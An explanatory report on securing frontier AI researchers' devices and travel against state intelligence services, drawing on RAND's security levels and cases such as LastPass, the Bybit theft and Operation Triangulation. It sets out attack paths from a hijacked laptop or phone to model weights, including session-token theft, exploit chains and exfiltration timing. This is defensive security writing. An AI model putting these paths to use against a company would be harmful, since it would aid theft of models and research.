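# Protecting AI researchers' devices and travel against state targeting

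## Why a researcher's laptop or phone matters to a foreign intelligence service

Device and travel security for AI researchers is the part of information security that covers the laptops and phones of people who build advanced AI models, in the office, at home and on trips. It mainly concerns staff at frontier AI companies, whose models match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. These companies have to plan for intelligence services as well as the criminals that most businesses plan for. Intelligence services have more money and patience than criminals, and their own country's law supports them.

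Much of the vocabulary comes from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) set out a framework for judging how well a company protects its trained models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended that framework to the know-how behind the models, for which laptops and phones matter much more.

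### What a state would want to take

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them can run the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, and those figures exclude much of the cost of talent and infrastructure. RAND also estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), so someone who steals the weights avoids nearly all of the expense.

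The thief also escapes the developer's controls. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, pointed out that a company cannot monitor a model running on someone else's machines, and that further training can remove the model's safeguards. He argued that the theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, even though better models soon follow, and that a model capable of serious harm stays capable of it after its successor appears.

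Algorithmic insights are the unpublished techniques and know-how behind a model. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves a model by training it on people's judgements of its answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a rival that had stolen this method before its inventors published it would have gained no working model, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. They therefore consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single set of weights.

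Insights also let developers do more with scarce hardware. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. A state that cannot buy enough advanced chips has an interest in such gains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example, because its models came close to leading American ones on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the computing power and budget. The example is weaker than it seems because the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported covered only the final training run, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A stolen technique is of little use to a thief without chips, data and engineers, though the thief could still pass it on to someone who has them.

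Devices also hold plans and contacts, including research priorities, release dates, security arrangements and the names of the people on each project. This material is more useful for preparing the next operation than for building a model. The SolarWinds intrusion began in 2019, and Nevo attributed it to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders copied emails, documents and certificates, along with directions for spreading further through the networks they had entered.

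A researcher's contacts are also useful for recruitment. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence (bribery, extortion, seduction, or coaxing a researcher into saying too much) as the highest-priority threat. A researcher's phone probably contains much of the information a recruiter would otherwise have to gather by hand.

### Why weights sit on servers and insights do not

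The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and hardly anyone needs to read them directly. Researchers and customers can query the model while its weights stay on a small number of guarded machines. RAND already expects this at the second of its five levels of protection, where a company stores weights only on servers, not on local devices. If a company follows that rule, a stolen laptop contains no weights, but it may still hold the means of reaching the servers.

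Nobody can lock up insights in the same way. They exist in code on developers' drives, internal documents, chat messages and people's memories, often all at once. People have to know a technique to apply it, so each additional team that uses it puts it on more devices and in more people's memories. An important idea can also be very small. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 report said that something like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

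This changes which attacks are worthwhile, because a camera pointed at a screen is useless for copying terabytes but may be enough to copy a diagram. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to centralise insights as far as they can, but accept that some will remain on endpoints. A researcher's device is therefore valuable for the information on it as well as for the access it gives to other systems.

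### The vocabulary of a device attack

An *endpoint* is a laptop, phone, tablet or workstation that a person uses to reach company systems. One example is the laptop an engineer uses to edit training code.

A *foothold* is the first device or account that an attacker controls and uses to move towards the real goal. In the breach of LastPass, a password manager company, the foothold was an employee's personal computer. According to RAND, the attackers exploited a flaw in a media program more than two years after a fix became available.

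A *session token* is a piece of data that keeps a user logged in. When a researcher signs in to the company's code repository with a password and a physical security key, the server gives the browser a token, often a cookie. The browser sends this token with every later request so that the researcher does not have to sign in again. A thief who copies the token may be able to enter the repository as that researcher without the password or the key.

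A *zero-day* is a software flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has issued a fix. Attackers reportedly exploited Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption program OpenSSL, for months before its public disclosure in 2014. A single zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the platform. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart found in 2017 that an average of 6.9 years passed between an exploit developer discovering a flaw and someone else publicly disclosing it.

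States can also get newly found security flaws without buying them. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese regulations require any researcher or organisation with a presence in China to report such flaws to the government, which passes them to its own offensive cyber units.

A *zero-click attack* takes over a device without any action by its user. In 2017 researchers disclosed eight Bluetooth flaws, affecting 5.3 billion phones, computers and other devices, that would have allowed this. An attacker within radio range could run code on a device even if its owner had never paired it with anything. The flaws show why teaching staff not to click on suspicious links gives only limited protection, though their discovery is not evidence that anyone used them against a target.

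An *exploit chain* is a set of flaws that an attacker uses in sequence to take control of a device. Modern phones isolate each app, so one flaw is often not enough. A typical chain might start with a flaw in how a messaging app handles pictures, which lets the attacker's code run inside the app. A second flaw would let the code escape the app's isolation, and a third would give it control of the operating system. Fixing any one of these flaws can break the chain.

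*Commercial spyware* is phone-surveillance software that companies sell to governments. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, is the best-known example. A government that buys such software does not need its own exploit developers to get into a researcher's phone.

Even a phone with no work files can be useful to an attacker. Nevo described research in which malware on a phone used the microphone to pick up typing on a nearby work computer and identified the password from the slightly different sound of each key.

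Two kinds of defensive software come up often in this field. *Mobile device management* (MDM) lets an employer set and check the configuration of phones and laptops, mostly to reduce the openings available to an attacker. For example, a company can block a phone from company email until its owner installs a missed security update. *Endpoint detection and response* (EDR) helps against attackers who get in anyway. It records what a device does, flags suspicious behaviour and can isolate the device. If someone opens an attachment and a hidden program starts reading the passwords saved in the browser, EDR may raise an alarm and disconnect the laptop while an analyst investigates.

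### How RAND grades attackers and defences

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. The 2026 report keeps the same attack classes and adds a parallel scale for insights, ISL1 to ISL5.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical examples | Matching level |
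|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies; also company insiders | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
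| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several. A capable hacking group that sends out an untargeted attack is acting at OC2. A company therefore has to estimate how much effort a foreign service would put into targeting it, which is harder than listing the services that might be interested. Insiders are in OC3 despite their small budgets because they already have access that outsiders would have to gain.

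Attackers at OC4 and above have the resources of a state, including legal cover, the ability to intercept communications infrastructure, and staff trained in hacking, physical break-ins and handling human sources.

Each security level is defined by the attackers it protects against. SL1 can likely stop amateur attempts, SL2 most opportunistic efforts by professionals, and SL3 crime syndicates or insiders. An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions". RAND says the top cyber-capable nations can execute such operations more than 100 times a year.

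That number is a country's capacity across all its targets, not a forecast of attacks on one company, but it does mean that OC4 operations are routine for such a country. Defences that stop "most" of these operations can still fail when attempts are repeated. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's defences stop 95 percent of OC4 operations and that foreign services attempt ten over some years. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is only about 60 percent.

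SL5 concerns the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritize above all others. An OC5 operation can have a budget of up to $1 billion, compared with $10 million for OC4. The claim made for SL5 is also more cautious, since an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of these top-priority operations, while an SL4 system "can likely" stop most of the routine ones.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the operations SL5 is meant to stop.

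RAND offers the levels as a tool for calibration rather than a standard to certify against. The experts behind them largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its insights. The device and travel rules differ greatly between levels.

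### Where a device is exposed

A researcher's device is exposed in three situations: at work, in private life and on a journey.

Sensitive information can be exposed even in a building the company controls. In 2016 experiments by the Ponemon Institute at 46 companies in eight countries, testers obtained sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts just by looking at screens and desks, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

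A company has very little control over its employees' security outside work. Employees own their home networks, family computers and personal phones, and their homes don't have guards to stop a burglar. The LastPass attackers got in through an employee's home computer.

Researchers who travel with a laptop or phone may take it into a country whose government wants the data on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that countries often gain access to travellers' devices at airports under the guise of a security inspection, and that capable intelligence services can access devices left in hotel rooms. AI researchers travel frequently to attend conferences and visit collaborators, and they often take a laptop that they continue to use for work when they return.

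## Tracing the path from a compromised device to the model weights

A company can judge how much harm a hacked device could do by diagramming the path from one employee's device to the model weights. At each step, the diagram shows what the attacker holds, what that gives access to next, and which control would stop the attacker there. Each diagram needs to cover a single employee because two engineers at neighbouring desks may have very different access, such as when one can start jobs on the training servers and the other can only edit the website.

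The example here is an invented research engineer who writes training code on a company laptop, discusses it in the company's chat and starts jobs on a cluster of servers. The weights are stored on that cluster, but she cannot download them.

### From the laptop to the servers

The path starts when the attacker's program runs on a researcher's laptop, perhaps because she opened a project that a stranger sent her. The program can then do most of what she can do on the laptop, including reading her files, and can record her typing. Application allowlisting (letting only approved programs run) can stop the attack at this stage, and endpoint detection and response (EDR) may shorten the intrusion. Both are harder to apply to engineers than to accountants, because engineers run unfamiliar code as part of their job.

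Next the attacker needs the company's servers to accept their requests. The laptop holds session tokens from the morning's logins, and often longer-lived keys that programs use to reach code or storage. The attacker can copy these to another computer. The company can make the copies useless by tying each login to a secret inside the laptop's security chip, or by having its servers refuse devices it does not manage. Neither measure stops an attacker who stays on the laptop and works through the engineer's open sessions, because those requests come from her machine. To help prevent this, the company can require a fresh check before the few actions that matter most, such as a tap on a physical security key before anyone changes access rights. The attacker then has to trick her into tapping the key at the right moment.

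With a working session, the attacker can read whatever code, documents and chat the engineer can read. These explain how the company trains its models and show who runs which system, and the code sometimes contains passwords. Compartmentalisation limits the loss by letting employees open only the projects they work on, though the attacker still gets the engineer's own project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the central principle for protecting insights, because it reduces both the number of devices that hold an insight and the number of people who know all of it.

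The engineer cannot copy the weights, but her code runs on machines that load them, so an attacker might be able to copy them by altering a training script or starting a job in her name. A company can block this path by requiring a second person to approve any code that runs near the weights. The rule only works if the servers reject all unapproved code, including quick experiments. RAND also proposes copy-resistant interfaces, which let programs use a model without being able to read out its weights.

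The attacker's last step is to get the weights out. A company can restrict where the servers holding the weights may send data, cap how much they send, and raise an alarm when traffic exceeds the cap. It usually cannot disconnect those servers altogether, because customers expect to query the model online at any hour.

### How long the data takes to leave

File size determines which of these steps an attacker needs. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, transferring it takes about 44 hours. The figures in the table are illustrative and assume the connection runs at full speed throughout.

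| What leaves | Size | At 100 Mbit/s, an office or home connection | At 10 Gbit/s, a server connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, one trillion parameters at 2 bytes | 2 TB | 44 hours | 27 minutes |
| The same weights, rounded to half a byte each | 500 GB | 11 hours | 7 minutes |
| A code repository | 50 MB | 4 seconds | Less than a tenth of a second |
| A million words of chat | About 6 MB | Half a second | Less than a hundredth of a second |

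The second row matters because a thief could round the numbers before sending them, at some cost in the quality of the model.

Model weights are hard to steal directly through a laptop. Many laptops could not store 2 terabytes, and nearly two days of uploading at full speed ought to attract attention. A laptop is still a useful entry point, because an attacker who gets from it to a server can use the server's much faster connection. The laptop alone is enough for stealing insights, because a four-second transfer looks like any other upload.

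A cap on outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights. If the servers holding the weights could send no more than 50 gigabytes a day to the outside, copying 2 terabytes would take 40 days. That delay helps only if someone is monitoring the traffic and can notice the copying.

The laptop can also give a thief the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The weights are of little use without it. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, for the same reasons that other insights are. A thief might also be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

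### The same exercise for a phone

A phone usually has no direct route to the training servers, so the path from a phone to the weights is indirect. Full control of a phone gives an attacker four main things.

| What the phone yields | What an attacker can do with it | Control that breaks the path |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Read technical discussion, learn who works on what, write convincingly as a colleague | Keep sensitive projects out of phone chat; delete old messages automatically |
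| Login approvals | Approve a login that the attacker started with a stolen password | Physical security keys in place of phone prompts and codes |
| Microphone | Listen to meetings and calls | Leave phones outside the room |
| Location | Learn when the researcher travels, whom they meet and when their laptop is unattended | Leave the phone behind for sensitive meetings; carry a different one on trips |

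Encrypted messaging does not help with the first row, because the phone has to decrypt each message to display it. Turning off an app's microphone or location permission does little against someone who controls the whole operating system. That level of control is hard to get and normally requires an exploit chain.

Only the login approvals lead towards the weights. An attacker who also has the engineer's password can use an approval to open their own session, and from there the path is the same as from her laptop. A company that uses physical keys for every login closes this route, but the other three rows still let an attacker steal an insight short enough to explain in a conversation.

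### LastPass, August 2022

The LastPass breach followed much of the laptop path and required compromising two devices. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, described the steps in its *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025).

The first device was a developer's company-issued MacBook. The attacker waited for the developer to log in and pass multi-factor authentication (a second check on top of the password), then used the developer's account to enter the company's development environment and copied 14 of about 200 code repositories. On 11 August, an Amazon detection service raised an alert because the attacker was trying to run commands that the account didn't have permission to use. Investigators never found out how the attacker got into the laptop, because the attacker had covered their tracks and a scheduled operating system upgrade happened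 at the same time.

The stolen code contained an encrypted key to the company's backup storage. To use it, the attacker also needed a decryption key and a separate access key. Only four senior employees kept the decryption key in their work password vaults, so LastPass believed the encrypted key was still safe. But LastPass (2023) later concluded that the attacker had used information from the first theft to choose targets for the second.

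On 12 August the attacker broke into the home computer of one of those four engineers through Plex, a media program that he used privately. They installed software that recorded his typing and captured his master password. The password opened both his personal and work vaults because he had linked them, as many LastPass employees did. The attacker also stole a cookie that marked the computer as trusted, which let them skip the multi-factor check. LastPass replaced its storage access keys between 16 and 18 August. On 20 August the attacker exported the engineer's vault, which evidently contained the new keys.

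Between 19 August and 22 September, the attackers copied the backup database. They had obtained the keys through the home computer, and they copied most of the data directly from cloud storage. Amazon's service raised its next alert on 15 October, more than three weeks after the copying ended. The alert went to a mailing list made up almost entirely of staff from a sister company, and it took 18 days to reach the LastPass security team.

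In Britain alone, the attacker took the email addresses of about 1.6 million people and the encrypted vaults of 1.2 million. The ICO saw no evidence that anyone had read the contents of a vault, but anyone holding copies can keep guessing master passwords on their own machines for years. TRM Labs, in *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach*, linked more than $35 million in stolen cryptocurrency to the breach, with new thefts as late as 2025. TRM Labs sells tracing services and inferred the link from transaction patterns. It found signs of Russian criminals in the laundering but did not claim to know who carried out the intrusion, so the LastPass case is evidence about the path an attacker can take rather than about how states behave.

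The ICO concluded that LastPass should have let employees open work vaults only on company-managed devices. That would have significantly reduced the risk but not removed it, because the first laptop was a company device. Separate master passwords would have helped less, because the attacker could have waited until the engineer typed the second one. I agree with the ICO's ranking, but would also have restricted the storage to requests from the company's own network, so that the stolen keys would not have worked from anywhere else.

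The vaults stolen from LastPass still had a layer of encryption that depended on each customer's password, whereas weights copied from a running server would be usable at once. LastPass ran its live service in its own data centres and kept only backups in Amazon's storage, and the attacker took those backups. An AI company that traced the path only to the servers running its newest model would miss backups and the copies that developers save during training.

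### Safe{Wallet} and Bybit, February 2025

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit guarded its reserves with Safe{Wallet}, a service that requires several people to approve a transfer. On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, and the FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea. The Safe{Wallet} team traced the attack to one developer's machine (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025).

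According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), the Safe developer was one of very few employees with higher access. On 4 February the developer downloaded a project that posed as a stock-investment simulator, probably after a stranger made contact. According to *Bit ByBit*, a reconstruction by the security software company Elastic, the attackers used the developer's session tokens to enter Safe's Amazon account on 5 February. They tried and failed to register their own multi-factor device, then explored the account until 17 February. By 19 February they had placed malicious code on Safe's website. On 21 February the code altered a Bybit transfer that the approvers believed was routine, and about 400,000 ether left the exchange. The attackers then removed their code.

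Multi-factor authentication did not stop the attackers because the developer had already passed it. The tokens lasted 12 hours, according to Elastic, and the attackers timed their activity to the developer's working day. They connected from a commercial VPN service and from a computer that identified itself as running Kali Linux, a system made for security testing. This suggests they were using copied tokens on their own machine. A rule that accepted sessions only from company-managed laptops would probably have blocked those connections, though the attackers could then have tried to operate through the developer's laptop.

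A second chance to stop the attackers came when they changed the website. One developer's session would not have been enough if every change to the live site had to go through a release process that required a second person's approval. Comparing the live site with the approved code would also have exposed the change during the two days it was there. Elastic lists the release process among the things that remain unknown, so it is unclear how far Safe already did either. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* reports that Safe called its findings preliminary because the attackers had deleted their malware and the record of their commands.

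The thieves redirected the money with a small change to code, so a cap on outgoing data would not have stopped them. Such a cap would still be an obstacle to stealing model weights, which are large files, but not to stealing insights. An intruder seeking insights could have copied whatever the developer's account could read on the second day. Bybit noticed its loss because the money was gone, but a company may never find out that an intruder has copied its code, because it still has the original.

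### Why controls against insiders also work here

In both cases the attackers used an employee's identity and access rights. A server can't easily distinguish an attacker with a working session from the employee it belongs to, so controls that limit what a dishonest employee can do also limit this attacker. Compartmentalisation, approval by a second person and caps on outgoing data all work without anyone having to determine whether the engineer is disloyal or has been hacked.

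Controls that depend on the employee's character do not protect against a compromised device. Background checks and the threat of prosecution may deter a dishonest engineer, but a compromised laptop is just as useful to a foreign service when its owner is honest.

Unlike an insider, an outside attacker also has to learn their way around. The intruders at Safe spent nearly two weeks exploring, and the first LastPass alert came from an account trying commands outside its rights. An engineer who had worked there for years would have known which commands to avoid. Monitoring for unusual account behaviour should therefore catch a new intruder more often than a careful insider, at least until the intruder has watched the account's owner long enough to copy her habits.

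## How often states attack the devices of technology employees

Nobody publishes a rate for these attacks, so risk assessors have to work from a handful of public cases. What investigators could prove varies widely among them. The Safe{Wallet} intrusion is among the best established. It began when a developer downloaded a file, but other attackers have taken over phones whose owners made no mistake.

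### How a phone attack works without a click

A phone starts processing a message before its owner looks at it. To show a preview of a picture, for example, the messaging software must open and decode the file. Anyone who knows the phone number can therefore send this software a file they designed.

The attack relies on a mistake in the decoding program. The program reads the picture's dimensions from the file and sets aside memory to match. If false dimensions lead it to set aside too little, the part of the picture that doesn't fit overwrites the adjacent memory, which may hold data that controls what the program does next. An attacker who chooses the overwriting data carefully can make the program run the attacker's instructions.

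Those instructions still run inside a sandbox, which isolates the app from the rest of the device. The attacker needs the rest of an exploit chain to escape it, often including a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The attacker can then install an implant, a program that copies messages, records sound and sends both to a server.

In 2021, customers of NSO Group used a chain of exploits called FORCEDENTRY to put Pegasus on iPhones. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found it on the phone of a Saudi activist. The attackers sent files through iMessage, which the iPhone processed automatically. The files had names ending in ".gif" but were PDF documents containing an image in a compression format meant for scanned pages. The decoder for this format miscalculated how much memory it needed. Google's Project Zero found that the attackers had combined more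 than 70,000 of the format's drawing commands into a small virtual computer inside the decoder, which prepared the escape from the sandbox. Apple fixed the flaw in September 2021.

Apple had already tried to block attacks through messages by adding BlastDoor, an isolated service that processes untrusted message data before the rest of the messaging system receives it. According to iVerify's *What's in a (Nick)name*, attackers designed FORCEDENTRY and a later exploit chain, BLASTPASS, specifically to bypass BlastDoor.

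### Phones taken over through iMessage

The best-documented attack of this kind on a technology company's staff targeted Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity firm. In June 2023 Kaspersky disclosed a campaign against iPhones that it named Operation Triangulation and dated back to at least 2019, as Security Affairs reported. The attackers compromised the phones of dozens of senior Kaspersky employees, according to SecurityWeek's *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Likely an Update to Operation Triangulation*. The campaign lasted about four years, but any one employee's phone may have been infected for much less time.

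Kaspersky discovered the attack while monitoring traffic on the office Wi-Fi network it reserved for mobile devices. Its investigators then examined backups of the phones, which contained partial copies of the phones' files with their timestamps. Schneier's *Operation Triangulation* quotes Kaspersky's account of using the backups to build a timeline that revealed traces of the infection.

The attack began with an iMessage attachment that ran code without any action by the recipient. Kaspersky says the attackers gained complete control of the device. It reported four zero-days to Apple, which fixed them. The chain also abused an undocumented hardware feature to change protected memory. It had 14 steps, according to The Stack's *Kaspersky burns 11,000 line NSA exploit*. The break-in itself is in little doubt, because Kaspersky had the infected phones and Apple's fixes confirm the flaws were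 real.

Nobody has proved who carried out the Operation Triangulation attacks. The Stack's *Kaspersky dishes dirt on Operation Triangulation attacks* reports that the FSB, Russia's security service, hinted that intelligence agencies from NATO countries were responsible after Kaspersky gave it the details. Russian agencies also blamed the American NSA. Intelligence services have an interest in blaming their rivals, so these accusations are weak evidence on their own.

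In March 2026, researchers described Coruna, a kit of iPhone exploits. Kaspersky found that one of Coruna's five kernel exploits was an updated version of one used in Triangulation, and that the other four used the same framework. It concluded that one author had written the kernel exploits for both. Kaspersky had not claimed this at first. Its researcher Boris Larin explained in The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Kit Reuses 2023 Triangulation Exploit Code in Recent Mass Attacks* (2026) that "shared vulnerabilities alone don't prove shared authorship", since two teams can find the same flaw.

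Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, quotes two press reports that link Coruna to the United States. Rocky Cole, a cofounder of the phone-security company iVerify, told WIRED that the kit had cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled code that others had publicly attributed to the US government. Two former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of Coruna.

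If both links hold, an American contractor probably wrote some of the code that attackers used against Kaspersky. That still would not identify the attackers, because a contractor can have more than one customer and exploit code can leak. Cole says Coruna leaked, and that both America's adversaries and criminal groups now use it.

iVerify reported its own suspected case in 2025, with much thinner evidence. The company collects crash logs from its customers' phones, and between April 2024 and January 2025 it analysed data from nearly 50,000 devices. On a few iPhones, the process that handles iMessage traffic had crashed while dealing with a "nickname update", the message that passes on a contact's chosen name and photo. One part of the software could change the data while another part was reading it, which could corrupt memory. iVerify named the flaw NICKNAME. An attacker would have needed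 only the target's phone number or Apple ID to attempt an exploit.

These crashes made up less than 0.001 percent of the logs and appeared only on the phones of people connected with political campaigns, media organisations, tech companies and governments in the European Union and the United States. SecurityWeek's *iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals* reports six suspected targets, all of whom Chinese state hackers had targeted before. On one phone, several message folders were altered and emptied 20 seconds after the crash, as happens when spyware removes its traces. Apple sent a senior European Union official a threat notification about 30 days after a crash.

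iVerify claimed only "moderate confidence" that the crashes came from attempted attacks, and it acknowledged that the emptied folders could have a harmless explanation. Apple rejected the claim entirely. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, told SecurityWeek that data from Apple's devices pointed to a conventional software bug, which the company had fixed in iOS 18.3, and that Apple knew of no credible sign of an attack.

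Much of iVerify's argument depends on who the victims were, so its strength depends on how many of the 50,000 phones belonged to similar people. If, for illustration, half did, six random crashes would all fall on such people about once in 64 times, which is unusual but not proof. If only a tenth did, the chance would be one in a million. Apple sees crash reports from far more phones than iVerify does, so it could settle the matter by showing that the crash also occurred on the phones of people nobody would target. Its statement to SecurityWeek gave no figures on this.

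NICKNAME is the only case here that allows even a rough estimate of how often phones are attacked. Even if all six suspected cases are real, they amount to about one phone in 8,000. That figure covers a single flaw in a group that includes many people at unusually high risk, so it is not a reliable estimate for a company's own staff. The term "tech companies" is also too broad to be evidence about AI developers.

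### Out-of-date phones attacked through websites

States also attack phones through flaws that the manufacturers have already fixed. Security researchers call these flaws *n-days*, and they work only on devices that have not received the update. They cost far less than zero-days, so an attacker can afford to use them on many people.

In November 2026 the French security company Sekoia described such a campaign in *Poisoned Source*. It attributed the attacks, with moderate to high confidence, to APT29, a group widely linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers used watering holes, which are websites infected to reach their visitors. They broke into some sites, including those of a Ukrainian gas producer and an American chemical industry association. They also set up copies of two real sites, one belonging to a luxury London hotel near the Ministry of Defence.

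The attackers' widest reach came through Plerdy, a Ukrainian company whose visitor-tracking script runs on thousands of websites. From 27 August to 3 September 2026, they used the script to deliver their own code. Those exposed included visitors to sites run by the Ukrainian army, special forces and drone manufacturers.

The code checked each visitor's phone and browser version and requested a matching exploit chain. On iPhones running iOS 16.7, the attackers took cookies, which could let them reuse logged-in sessions. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers target iOS and Android users with n-day exploits* (2026) reports that on iOS 18.5 they could take almost everything, including messages, stored passwords, photos and location data. On some Android phones, they took browser cookies, saved logins and Wi-Fi passwords. None of the malware stayed on the phone after sending the data.

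Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign*, uses "zero-click" loosely, because the device's owner had to open an infected page. The owner did not have to click on anything suspicious on the page, and most of the infected pages were on websites that visitors had good reason to trust.

The Android chain needed one flaw in the Chrome browser and another in a graphics driver. Mediasat's *Hackers hijacked Ukraine’s Plerdy tracker to target phones* (2026) dates the browser fix to March 2026 and the driver fix to August 2025. A vulnerable phone had therefore missed a browser update for more than five months and a system update for about a year, either of which would have stopped the attack. Sekoia says up-to-date phones were safe from the whole campaign, but Mediasat also mentions a separate attack on Google's Pixel phones,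 disclosed in September 2026, that used a previously unknown flaw.

Sekoia bases its attribution to APT29 on traces of a 2025 operation by the group on one of the infected sites, a victim list centred on Ukraine, and similarities with attacks on visitors to Mongolian government websites. Google had linked the Mongolian attacks to APT29 with only moderate confidence (Lecigne, *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*), so the similarities are weaker evidence than they first appear. The exploits are also weak evidence of the group's identity, because Sekoia thinks APT29 obtained them from a third party, and other attackers have used the kit behind the iOS 18.5 chain against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Malaysia.

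The number of phones the attackers got into is unknown. Thousands of sites use Plerdy's script, but Infosecurity Magazine's *APT29 Watering Holes Target Unpatched iPhones and Android Devices* (2026) says the compromise exposed hundreds of those sites, and only visitors with an out-of-date phone of a targeted type were at risk.

Nothing published suggests that APT29 was looking for AI researchers. In the Mongolian attacks, the code collected cookies only for specific websites, but in 2026 it collected every cookie in the browser. A researcher with an old phone who looked up the London hotel through the fake site could have had their email session stolen, even if APT29 did not know who they were.

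### Stolen logins among people who work on AI

The attacks most clearly connected to AI targeted online accounts. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes a phishing campaign against American AI policy experts in July 2026. Proofpoint, an email security company, calls the group responsible TA419 and considers it aligned with China. In one set of emails, the group posed as a former senior White House science official and invited its targets to join a fake AI policy committee.

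In February 2026 the same group, TA419, had impersonated a senior Anthropic employee in an email to an analyst at an American think tank, asking for feedback on "Military Integration of Claude". The US military's use of Anthropic's models was in dispute at the time. The target worked outside the company, so this was not an attack on Anthropic's staff, but it does show that a foreign service can find it useful to impersonate an AI company's employees.

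The first July emails contained no malicious links, so a filter or a cautious reader had little to notice. Anyone who replied received a link to a fake file-sharing page. A click there opened a Microsoft login prompt in what looked like a separate browser window but was drawn inside the page. The attackers' server relayed whatever the victim typed to Microsoft and completed a real login. One-time codes therefore worked normally, and the attackers' tools captured the session cookie issued at the end, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026).

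Stealing a login this way doesn't require malware on the victim's laptop, so EDR may have nothing to detect. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* reports Proofpoint's advice to use passkeys, which work only at the real website's address.

Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reports that the group targeted fewer than ten people in this campaign and seemed to Proofpoint to be interested in how the United States makes policy, rather than in stealing technology. Stan also mentions files carrying malware, but Help Net Security and ITPro do not. China has repeatedly denied American hacking allegations.

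In 2024 Proofpoint reported that a China-linked group, which it called UNK_SweetSpecter, had targeted Western organisations working on generative AI. The targets included OpenAI employees. In its account of the campaign, ITPro does not say whether the group got into any of their devices or accounts.

### Commercial spyware in 2026

Pegasus remains in use five years after FORCEDENTRY. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that the phone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protest movement, was hacked with Pegasus in 2026. Related investigations found that attackers had targeted at least 14 people in Serbia, including activists and opposition politicians, with advanced spyware that year.

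Citizen Lab treats an Apple threat notification as strong evidence that someone targeted the recipient with this kind of spyware. By that standard, the notification sent to the European Union official is strong evidence that the official was targeted, but it does not show that the attacker used the NICKNAME flaw.

The Serbian victims were political opponents, so the case is better evidence of which tools governments can buy than of the danger to engineers. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, has no security product to sell, and its *Threat landscape about mobile devices* offers some support. The agency says it handled several cases of phones compromised by spyware over three years. CERT-FR (2025), its incident-response team, also lists phone attacks sponsored by companies and by private parties to lawsuits, so an AI researcher with a compromised phone should not assume that a government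 did it.

### How strong the evidence is

The table has separate grades for the evidence of a break-in and the evidence about who was responsible, because one can be strong while the other is weak.

| Case | Evidence of a break-in | Evidence of who did it | Relevance to AI company staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe{Wallet}, 2025 | Strong: traced to one developer's machine | Fairly strong: the FBI named North Korea | High: a developer with unusual access |
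| Operation Triangulation, 2019 to 2023 | Strong: infected phones, and flaws that Apple fixed | Weak: Russian accusations and indirect links to an American contractor | High: dozens of senior staff at a technology company |
| NICKNAME, 2024 to 2025 | Weak to moderate, and Apple disputes it | Weak: circumstantial links to China | Moderate: some suspected targets had ties to tech companies |
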